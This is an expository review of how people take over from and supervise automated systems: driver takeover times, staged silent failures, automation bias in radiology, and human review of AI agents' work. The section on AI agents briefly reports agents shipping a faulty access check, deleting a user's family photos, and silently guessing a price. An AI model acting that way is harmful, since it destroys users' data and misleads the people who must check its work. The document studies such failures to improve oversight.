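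Zhang and colleagues analysed the times in three ways. They compared conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and combined the two in one statistical model. All three analyses linked shorter average times to:

- a more urgent situation
- no handheld device
- no side task that the driver had to look at
- an earlier takeover in the same experiment
- a request that drivers could hear or feel, as opposed to a purely visual request or none

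Age had no consistent effect. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. A correlation across studies may reflect other differences between the studies, and a comparison within one study may apply only to that study's set-up.

Takeover time is hard to interpret because drivers tend to take longer when they have more time available. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, though they could surely have acted sooner. Because a slow time under a long budget may mean only that the driver saw no need to rush, Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

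Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In the 14 studies that gave both figures, the mean was about 12% above the median because a few slow responses pulled it up. If takeover times follow a lognormal curve, as reaction times often do, we can use that gap to estimate roughly how long the slowest drivers take. With a mean of 3.0 seconds, about one driver in 20 would need more than 5.9 seconds, and about one in 44 (2.3%) would need more than 7. A system that allows 7 seconds would therefore give those 2.3% too little time, even though 7 seconds is more than twice the mean.

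Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about averages in a training presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and stress that the meta-analysis covered takeover time, not takeover quality. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the meta-analysis with finding that longer time budgets generally lengthen takeover times and improve performance. The claim about performance has weaker support, from a narrative review of 11 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise in their introduction.

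### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

Many experiments allow 7 seconds for a takeover, and Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds on the road. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, argues that no fixed time suits everybody and that the car should adjust it to the driver and the situation. The dissertation cites a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds from Zhang and colleagues as the spread across 520 takeovers, but those figures are averages and medians of groups. Individual drivers must therefore vary even more, which strengthens Liang's case.

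Giving drivers too little time to take over leads to crashes, but Liang warns that giving them too much can also be dangerous. A driver who hears a request long before any trouble is visible may take it for a false alarm and stop paying attention. The proposal applies to planned takeovers, such as those for roadworks or the end of a motorway, which the car can detect in advance. When something suddenly blocks the lane, there is no time to spare, and Liang leaves those cases to automatic emergency manoeuvres.

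An adaptive time budget requires a forecast of how long a particular driver will take, and current forecasts are weak. For instance, drivers' ratings of their own spare capacity poorly predicted how long any one takeover would last. The budget could also keep growing, because drivers take longer when they have more time. If a car gave a driver 10 seconds because she took 5 last time, she might take 6 next time, and the car might then extend the budget again.

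The time budget has to be longer than the takeover time, because a driver may need more time to act after taking control. The driver in the PADA-AD example switched the automation off at 2.8 seconds but did not steer until 5.8 seconds. One of Liang's chapters deals with the time left in the budget after takeover, called the takeover buffer. For the delivery vehicle, a request has to come early enough for the operator to reach the controls and find out which lane is open.

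### Predicting a takeover from eye and body signals

Models that score readiness from gaze are often trained on people's opinions of a driver. Takeover tests make it possible to predict what the driver does. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) made such predictions in a simulator study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, reported in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*. The 32 participants (average age 26) played Tetris while the car drove, and had to take over several times.

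Han and colleagues tested several kinds of machine learning on the signals recorded before each request. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best, using the last 11 seconds of data. Sweat on the skin was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate. The 11-second window may not hold for other drivers, since the researchers picked the best of many combinations of model and window in one small, young group. They see promise in models that adapt to each driver, but these would have to learn from that driver's own takeovers.

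Their second study tested an aid for drivers rather than a way to assess them. When another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot during a takeover, a red box flashed around the side mirror for 4 seconds. Drivers were less likely to hit that vehicle when they got this warning. Only 12 people took part, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, studied why drivers' physiological signals predict how well they take over. In a simulator, 42 drivers each received 21 takeover requests, with 10 seconds to take over each time. They had to leave the motorway, avoid an accident or slow down for fog. Before each request, most drivers were doing memory, arithmetic or direction-finding tasks aloud. The researchers recorded eye movements, heartbeat,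 breathing and skin signals for the 2 minutes before each request, and fitted a model of how these related to trust, workload and the takeover.

The signals were linked to takeover time and quality only indirectly, through trust and workload, and the links were very weak. A difference of one standard deviation in eye activity went with a difference of 0.056 standard deviations in takeover time and 0.024 in quality. Drivers with a higher workload took over more slowly. Drivers who trusted the automation more also took over more slowly, but more smoothly.

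Drivers rated their trust and workload after each takeover. Wang and colleagues told them to base the ratings on the time before the request, but the takeover may still have influenced their answers. The quality score counts heavy braking, strong acceleration or deceleration, and distance from the middle of the lane as signs of a poor takeover, although some scenarios required drivers to slow down or change lanes. The model allowed for differences between scenarios, but a driver who braked firmly for fog could still score worse than one who barely slowed.

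Wang and colleagues found no association between takeover time and takeover quality, although they had expected slower takeovers to be worse. With 812 usable takeovers, they would probably have detected a strong association. A monitoring system that learns to predict fast reactions may therefore be no use for predicting safe ones.

A warning about which drivers will be slowest to take over is also more useful than a prediction of the average takeover time. *Towards Safer Automated Driving* (Kim and Jo, 2026) uses a random forest to predict who will have a long takeover time.

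### Readiness as evidence that builds up to a threshold

Gonçalves and colleagues propose a way to link a driver's state to the chance of a crash. They adapt a model of decision-making in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to act. In their version, a ready driver starts with some of the evidence and so needs less time to gather the rest.

They take their definition of readiness from an ISO report on human performance and state in automated driving, which they cite as ISO/TR 20195-1 in the text but as ISO/TR 21959-1:2020 in the reference list. The reference list is almost certainly right, because Schömig and colleagues cite the second part of the same report as ISO/TR 21959-2.

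Readiness at the moment of the request, R, is a weighted sum of measures m of the driver's mental and physical state:

R = i₁m₁ + i₂m₂ + …

The weights i come from fitting the model to data. In each time step after the request, the driver gains a random amount of evidence X from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². After t steps, the total is

E(t) = R + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₜ

The driver acts when E reaches 1. Both μ and σ depend on the scenario, because people understand a simple scene faster than a complicated one.

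To set a limit for a monitoring system, Gonçalves and colleagues use a safety standard for cars, ISO 26262. They class a situation as highly controllable if drivers avoid harm more than 99% of the time. The monitor should therefore require enough initial readiness to give the driver a 99% chance of reaching the threshold within the time budget. The evidence gathered in t steps is normally distributed with mean tμ and variance tσ². It exceeds tμ − 2.33σ√t with 99% probability, so the lowest acceptable readiness is

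R_min = 1 − (tμ − 2.33σ√t)

With invented values of μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.10 per second, R_min is 1 − (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.50 for a budget of 3 seconds and about 0.27 for a budget of 4 seconds. A driver with a readiness of 0.40 would therefore pass with 4 seconds but fail with 3.

Gonçalves and colleagues call the amount in brackets the 99th percentile, but under their formula drivers must exceed it 99% of the time, so it is the 1st percentile. Using the 99th percentile would set the limit for the 3-second budget at 1 − (0.90 + 0.40) = −0.30, and the monitor would pass every driver whose readiness was zero or more.

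The researchers tried the model on existing simulator data from 28 people, who each experienced two critical events. The car drove itself for 100 seconds while participants did a memory task. Then a flashing symbol indicated that the system was uncertain, and the car in front braked hard, which left 3 seconds before a collision. The researchers estimated readiness from three eye measures: how unpredictably the gaze moved, how the eyelids moved in a blink (a sign of drowsiness), and a running score of attention to the road. They tried 100,000 random combinations of the model's parameters and kept the one that fitted the reaction times best.

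Gonçalves and colleagues report that the model predicted whether a driver would crash with 88.5% accuracy. Crashes were rare, and their table of results implies that always predicting "no crash" would have been right about 85% of the time. The model caught only 45% of the crashes. The paper gives this figure, 0.452, as the F1 score, which combines the share of crashes caught with the share of crash predictions that were correct, but the F1 score calculated from the same table is 0.53.

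These results come from the data used to fit the model, so it would probably predict new drivers less accurately. The 99% limit is less well supported because, with only 56 takeovers, of which about eight ended in a crash, it depends mostly on the assumed bell curve. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers avoid a crash would require about 299 independent takeovers in a row without one.

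The model also counts any reaction within 3 seconds as a success. It assumes that drivers act when they have gathered enough evidence, and leaves out automatic reactions to the alert, such as braking or swerving before understanding the scene. The PADA-AD studies suggest that these reactions become common when time is short.

Gonçalves and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and say that the parameters apply only to the scenario that produced them. At the delivery desk, a limit fitted to roadworks would not apply to a van that pulls out, because the time budget and the speed at which operators grasp the problem would change. A company would have to stage each kind of event with enough operators to fit the model again. That may be worth the effort for a handful of well-defined dangers. It is harder to use such limits in a monitor that runs all day, because nobody knows which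 danger will come next.

### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies took place in simulators, where people can crash without getting hurt. On roads, researchers often use a Wizard of Oz car, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automation. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, reviews this work. One study with a partly hidden driver found that people responded faster on the road than in simulators, and two others found that people became faster over several rides.

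Real danger may make people react faster in the road tests, but these tests are also easier in that researchers cannot safely put a barrier in front of a driver who is looking at her phone. A quick response to a request to take over on a clear road is therefore poor evidence that she would also choose the right lane in an emergency.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, compared drivers' gaze around take-over requests with their gaze in ordinary driving. On public roads, 30 drivers received four requests each and pressed two buttons on the wheel to take over. Their attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds after a request to return to normal. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that drivers may take control before they are aware of their surroundings.

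Some of that time was useful, because a driver who has just taken over has good reasons to look at the mirrors and the dashboard. But the result fits Lu's finding that people need several seconds to take in the traffic around them. The driver in the PADA-AD example had passed the beacons after 9 seconds, so on a real road she could have completed the whole manoeuvre while still building up a picture of the traffic.

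In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), 30 drivers also received four requests, each after 5 or 6 minutes of automated driving. These periods were longer than the 45 seconds in PADA-AD but much shorter than a commute. The study examined how the drivers' responses depended on where they were looking and how many requests they had already received.

In her doctoral thesis, Pipkorn concludes that the effects of driving automation look less severe in realistic tests than earlier research suggested. When the request to take over came before the dangerous event, drivers generally dealt with the event about as well as drivers in a comparison condition. An early enough request can give people time to recover, even if their eyes wander at first.

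Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a Wizard of Oz car in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors had a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, and were allowed to look away while the system was on. Most still watched the traffic and tried to anticipate problems. The researchers conclude that an assessment should cover how a driver manages the system as a whole, not just how the driver reacts to a request to take over.

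That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence of how ordinary owners behave. The assessors knew that a person was driving, and they had to think aloud throughout, which would keep almost anyone attentive. Evidence from ordinary owners may also take a long time to gather, because some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing low demand, high costs and the few situations in which the systems work.

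### What an expected request cannot test

Participants in a takeover test know that a request will come. In PADA-AD, they get one about every 75 seconds. Schömig and colleagues found strong effects of learning and expectation in the first version of their test, so they cut the number of takeovers and added more stretches where no lane change was needed. These changes make the right response harder to guess, but drivers still know that they will soon have to respond.

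Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster when they have done so before, which suggests that tests with repeated requests may underestimate how long drivers take in ordinary use. A car's owner may go weeks without a request and then get one while she is absorbed in an email. Testers can best approximate this situation by analysing each person's first request separately, but 20 drivers then provide only 20 observations. If 18 of them take over in time, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 70% to 97%.

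A short test also cannot show how months of unnecessary requests affect the way operators respond. If vehicle 3 requests help at every set of cones but then usually gets past them without it, the operator may learn to finish what she is doing before responding. In a 15-minute test with 12 requests and a researcher watching, she will probably answer them all promptly.

A request to take over gives the operator much of the information she would otherwise have to find herself. If vehicle 3 sends a request 6 seconds into the roadworks scenario, she learns that something is wrong and which vehicle needs her. If her console lets her act at once, she could press the stop button at 8 seconds and pass the test even if she had been looking only at vehicle 1. In the original scenario, vehicle 3 sends no request, and she would have to notice the cones herself.

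## Tests of noticing failures without a warning

When vehicle 3 fails silently, the operator has 12 seconds to detect that its path leads into the closed lane, decide that the software is wrong rather than following a diversion she hasn't heard about, and send the stop command. A takeover request leaves her little to detect or decide, so testers have to stage silent failures separately.

### Events that call for a known response

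Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson of MIT describe a method for this, called testable responses, in Garland and Endsley's proceedings. The tester stages a simulator event that requires a clear action from anyone aware of it, then records whether the operator takes that action. Fracker calls such measures implicit, because the tester infers awareness from how an event affects the operator's work.

Their main example is a 1993 flight-simulator study by Midkiff and Hansman. Two-pilot airline crews flew three legs and met nine staged events, which the researchers chose because pilots had rated them important in a survey. The crews could learn about the events by overhearing controllers and other pilots on the shared radio channel. In one event, the messages suggested that another aircraft was still on the runway where the crew was about to land. An aware crew should have broken off the landing at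 once.

Crews often did something less decisive, such as asking the controller or each other whether they had heard correctly. In another event, the controller failed to turn the crew towards the runway, although the crew could hear the aircraft ahead and behind getting their instructions. The pilots' behaviour indicated that they had noticed, but they did not react strongly because they were reluctant to assume a controller had made a mistake. These pilots would have scored as aware on a freeze probe. A supervisor who trusts the software may also notice a failure but hesitate to act on it.

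Pritchett and colleagues also mention a simulator study of autopilot modes, in which pilots' reactions often differed from what they later said they would do. This is a good reason to give a staged failure more weight than an answer to "What would you do now?"

At the delivery desk, a tester might interpret the operator's responses like this:

| Response before 12 s | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
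| Stops only vehicle 3 | She noticed the error, judged it correctly and acted. |
| Stops all four vehicles | She knew something was wrong, but perhaps not what. |
| Opens vehicle 3's picture or calls a colleague | She noticed something but wasn't sure that the software was wrong. |
| Does nothing | She missed the problem, or saw it and trusted the vehicle. |

Questioning the participant right after the run can help separate the two explanations in the last row, provided the tester stops the run at 12 seconds, before the crash reveals the answer.

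The event also has to unfold in the same way for everyone, which is hard when operators' own actions change the scene. In a flight simulator, a planned collision course disappears if the pilot flies more slowly than expected. Pritchett and colleagues describe software that adjusts the other aircraft's flight in response to the pilot's actions. For the roadworks, the simulator should trigger vehicle 1's request for help when vehicle 3 is 60 metres from the barrier, not at a fixed time. Otherwise, an operator who slowed vehicle 3 earlier would face a different situation from her colleagues.

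Testing someone with a single event reveals little about how they do the rest of the job. In the same proceedings, Vidulich warns that implicit measures can be too narrow, while broad outcomes such as the number of enemy aircraft shot down also depend on luck and equipment. Staging a varied set of events is a reasonable compromise. The delivery desk might stage the roadworks, a frozen camera picture and a vehicle taking a wrong turning.

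### Rarity, visibility and surprise

Silent failures may be so rare in ordinary work that reproducing their frequency in a test is impractical. If an AI system makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 outputs, a reviewer would have to check about 10,000 outputs to see ten mistakes. Testers therefore plant failures more often, but this changes how people behave. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they give up searching sooner. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) also raises the concern that a list with more cancers than usual may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. People therefore probably catch a larger share of failures in a test than they would in ordinary work.

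A failure must also be visible enough that an attentive person could catch it. Otherwise, testers can't learn anything from a miss. They can check this by showing a recording to people who know it contains a failure. People can still overlook things that are easy to see. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not see it. An operator concentrating on vehicle 1 could miss the cones in the same way.

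Testers then have to decide how much to tell people. A general caution that the software can fail is realistic, because any supervisor should have had one in training. A specific hint, such as to watch for roadworks, would spoil the test. General cautions may not help much. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study crashed despite explicit instructions about the car's limits. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that clinicians followed wrong AI advice on chest images even when told the system was unreliable.

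Only the first failure a person meets is a true surprise. After that, she knows that the system can fail and may guess that the tester is planting failures. Each participant can therefore provide only one observation of how people handle an unexpected failure, which is the situation that matters most in highly reliable systems. If a tester stages ten failures per person and averages the results, the average mostly reflects how well people watch when they expect trouble. As with takeover requests, testers should report the first failure separately.

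### Wrong AI advice in medical images

Medical images suit this kind of test because experts can settle the right answer beforehand. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what appeared to be an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The supposed AI suggested the correct category for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

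| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Each radiologist's accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions was measured on different mammograms, so part of the gap may be due to harder images among those with wrong suggestions.

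The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The system also made wrong suggestions for 30% of mammograms, which gave radiologists more reason to become suspicious than a better system would, so reliance on a real product could be even stronger. But radiologists may also take more care when a patient's treatment depends on their answer.

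In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided comparing different images by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. The radiologists were looking for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery). The researchers chose ten scans in which the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, so they did not have to invent any errors.

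The inexperienced readers were certain that these places were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the very experienced readers. We can't yet conclude that experience protects people, because each group had only three readers and wrong suggestions strongly affected very experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

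The software also helped inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But many readers were not very concerned about aneurysms the software might miss, because they trusted that its makers had designed it to find as many as possible. A missed aneurysm is harder to notice than a false mark, because nothing on the scan prompts a second look.

Two of the radiologists would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. A recommendation for another scan is therefore weak evidence that a radiologist believes the software, so testers also need to record what radiologists think of its findings.

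Wrong advice had a smaller effect in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), in which participants interpreted images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong (9.6 points among students) and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. Committing to an answer first may partly protect people from wrong advice, but the readers and images also differed from those in the mammography experiment.

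People may also follow a first opinion just because it came first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers of mammograms when the first reader was an AI system and when it was a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. A test that includes only AI advice can't separate trust in AI from deference to any earlier opinion.

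### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents that write code or carry out tasks on the web often hand over finished work, so the reviewer may have minutes or hours to check it instead of seconds, but failures that give no warning still get through. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the fault went into more than 170 apps.

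Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted such faults. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and one that passed them but had a silent defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

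They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures to fix a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers also traced how far each review got:

| Step | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
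| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these steps. When reviews failed, it was usually because people checked the wrong things. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Counting only how many checks people ran would not have distinguished useless reviews from good ones.

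In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant, which is perception without comprehension in the three-level model.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But a tester can't take a longer time as a sign of a more careful review, because fixing the defect also takes time.

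Participants noticed 10 of 36 defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one later reported suspecting a trap because of those results. Practice may have helped too. The first round is therefore the better guide to ordinary work (95% interval about 16% to 44%). However, some participants had already met the visible failure, so even that round was not purely a test of surprise.

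A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people were in the second group. Chance probably accounts for some of the drop, because participants who had not yet met the visible failure in a round fixed 39% of the silent defects. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about that level.

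Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested people on mistakes that an agent made on its own. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

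Twelve other employees then each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They judged four using the agent's standard record of its steps and four using a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the standard record and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers.

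The new display reduced the time people took to catch an error from 271 to 230 seconds. But when people missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). A designer who measured only speed and confidence would have considered the new display a clear success.

Testers can also plant errors while someone works. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) describes a tool that suggests the next line of code to students as they type. The tool is designed to occasionally suggest a line that doesn't fit what the student is trying to do. The paper compares this with a method by Harbarth, who gave people wrong routes as AI suggestions in a driving task. A student who accepts a misleading line may not be paying attention, or may plan to correct it, so the tester also has to look at what the student does next.

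### Hits, false alarms and d′

As with SACRI, the tester has to count both hits (errors caught) and false alarms (correct outputs wrongly flagged), because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The test therefore has to include correct outputs. At the delivery desk, this means staging some roadworks that the vehicle will pass safely.

The most common index that combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

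d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell errors from correct outputs, and a higher d′ means the person tells them apart better.

Suppose two reviewers each check 50 outputs, of which 10 contain planted errors.

| | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | H | F | d′ |
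|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 |
| Reviewer B | 6 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.90 |

The last column uses unrounded scores. Reviewer B is better at telling errors from correct outputs but more reluctant to flag. If the usual assumptions behind d′ hold (two bell curves of equal width), reviewer B could catch about 91% of errors by becoming as willing to flag as reviewer A. Asking B to flag more readily might therefore produce a better reviewer than either is now.

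If neither changes, the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Reviewer A catches two more errors but raises ten more false alarms, so A is preferable if missing an error is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. That is likely if the output is an access check for medical records. Reviewer B is preferable if errors are easy to fix later and each false alarm takes an hour to investigate.

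If only 2% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors and 980 correct results. Reviewer A would catch 16 errors and raise 294 false alarms, and reviewer B would catch 12 and raise 49. Each extra error that A catches now comes with about 61 extra false alarms instead of five. A reviewer who does better on a test in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong can therefore be a poor choice for a job in which errors are much rarer.

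A d′ based on ten errors is also very imprecise. The two reviewers' values differ by 0.53, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.9, so reviewer A may actually discriminate better.

The formula also fails when somebody raises no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. This happened with the new display in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. On the pooled results, this gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the old display and 2.2 for the new one, but the apparent improvement depends on two answers.

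### False threats in real baggage

Airport security has tested screeners with false threats during live work for more than two decades, probably longer than any other field has used such a test. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who sees the threat presses a button, and a message explains that it was false. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss. The software records each screener's hits over months of ordinary shifts.

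The method suits baggage screening because mistakes in the test are harmless. The screener can examine the real picture of the bag again in a few seconds, and missing a false gun endangers no one. The method also gives screeners regular practice at finding things they might otherwise not see for years.

If frequent false threats keep screeners alert, their scores may overstate how well screeners perform without those threats. Screeners may also come to recognise the stored images, or notice that an added image doesn't quite blend in with the bag. False alarms are harder to score than hits, since a screener may have had good reason to stop a bag that turned out to be harmless.

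Screeners working without automatic detection decide for themselves whether a bag is safe. Supervisors of automation have the added difficulty of overruling software, as when the operator at the delivery desk has to intervene after the software has classified the path as clear. A good score at finding guns is therefore little evidence that somebody would contradict an automated system.

The delivery company could copy the method by drawing false cones into vehicle 3's live picture and a false path on the map. The console would have to intercept the operator's stop command, or a real vehicle would halt in traffic for no reason. She might also miss a real problem with vehicle 1 while she dealt with the false one. The company could limit the test to quiet periods, but it would then learn little about busy ones. Testers can plant defects in AI-written code more safely by working in a separate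 copy and keeping a list of the defects so that none reaches customers.

### How planted failures differ from real ones

Testers have to choose failures that they can describe and score, so planted failures are often more obvious than real ones. Results can also depend heavily on which failures they choose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not seen in their pilot sessions. Using either task alone would have given a misleading picture of how well programmers review code.

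Researchers can make the failures more realistic by copying them from records of past incidents. But these records contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the hardest to detect will be missing.

As with freeze probes, people learn what the tester is looking for, and colleagues warn each other. Varying the failures helps to prevent this, and testers can count false alarms to help detect it. If hits and false alarms both rise while d′ stays the same, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct work.

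A supervisor can also notice a failure too late to prevent the damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing, and noticed the failure only after a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

Testers therefore need to set a deadline for each planted failure and count only the alarms raised before it. If three of reviewer A's eight hits came after the code had gone live, the useful hit rate would fall from 80% to 50%, and d′ from 1.37 to 0.52. For a document, the deadline may be when somebody sends it. For an agent that deletes files or makes payments, it may be before the agent starts, and testing how well people review finished work would then be unsuitable.

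## How well awareness scores predict performance

People with higher awareness scores perform better on average, but the link is weak and varies greatly between studies. This matters when testers use probes, ratings or eye data to predict who would intervene in a failure, because these measures, unlike a staged failure, do not record whether an operator acts. Green and colleagues tell military testers that higher awareness goes with better performance and fewer errors, which is true only on average.

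### An average correlation of 0.26

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 correlations between measures of situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. Their public data file, described in metadat's *Dataset on Situation Awareness and Task Performance Associations*, covers tasks such as simulated driving, where awareness might mean knowing the vehicle's speed and performance might be measured by the number of collisions.

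The average correlation between awareness scores and performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for a single result was −0.15 to 0.60. If the underlying correlations follow a bell curve, that range implies that about a tenth of them are negative and about a tenth are above 0.50. According to metadat, about 61% of the variation between results reflects real differences between them rather than chance in small samples. A tester therefore can't assume that 0.26 applies to a particular job and set of questions.

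The average correlation seems fairly stable. *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the analysis, found an average of 0.24 across 492 results from 38 papers. None of the ten measures in the final analysis stood out as a strong predictor of performance, and the average correlation for each was medium (about 0.30 by convention) or lower.

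*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026), sounds more favourable. It describes the association between awareness and performance as moderately positive. Only some of its 265 effect sizes concern performance, and the rest relate awareness to seven possible influences on awareness, such as the type of task. If "moderate" has its conventional meaning of a correlation near 0.3, the two analyses found much the same thing. Yuan and colleagues call awareness a core element of safe decisions, while Bakdash and colleagues call its validity for performance weak, but reasonable people could describe a correlation of that size either way.

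### What 0.26 means for a group of operators

Squaring the correlation gives 0.07, so differences in awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Another way to picture it is to split operators at the median on both scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that someone above the median in awareness is also above the median in performance is

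½ + arcsin(r)/π = ½ + 0.263/3.142 = 0.58

Among 100 operators, that would look like this:

| | Performance above the median | Performance below the median |
|---|---|---|
| **Awareness above the median** | 29 | 21 |
| **Awareness below the median** | 21 | 29 |

If awareness and performance were unrelated, every cell would hold 25 operators. The same formula gives the chance that, of two operators picked at random, the one with the higher awareness score also performs better. That chance is 45% for a correlation of −0.15 and 70% for a correlation of 0.60, the two ends of the plausible range.

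A correlation of 0.26 can describe a difference that matters, even though these figures make it look negligible. Suppose that operators either are or are not aware of the closed lane, that half of them are, and that half of all runs end with vehicle 3 stopped in time. A correlation of 0.26 then means that 63% of the aware operators stop the vehicle in time, compared with 37% of the others. A company with thousands of trips a week would want to close that gap, even though awareness predicts the wrong outcome for 37% of the operators in each group.

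### Why Endsley reached a stronger conclusion

Endsley concluded in her 2021 review that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well, and reported high predictiveness scores. According to a critique of the review by Bakdash and colleagues, she gave a study a full point if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant in the expected direction, half a point if its best result was only marginally significant, and no points otherwise. A study with one significant correlation out of ten therefore got the same score as a study with ten out of ten.

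The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations per measure. The table shows how often a study of that size would receive the full point, assuming for simplicity that its correlations are independent.

| Correlations reported | If the true correlation is 0 | If the true correlation is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 41% |
| 3 | 14% | 79% |
| 10 | 40% | over 99% |

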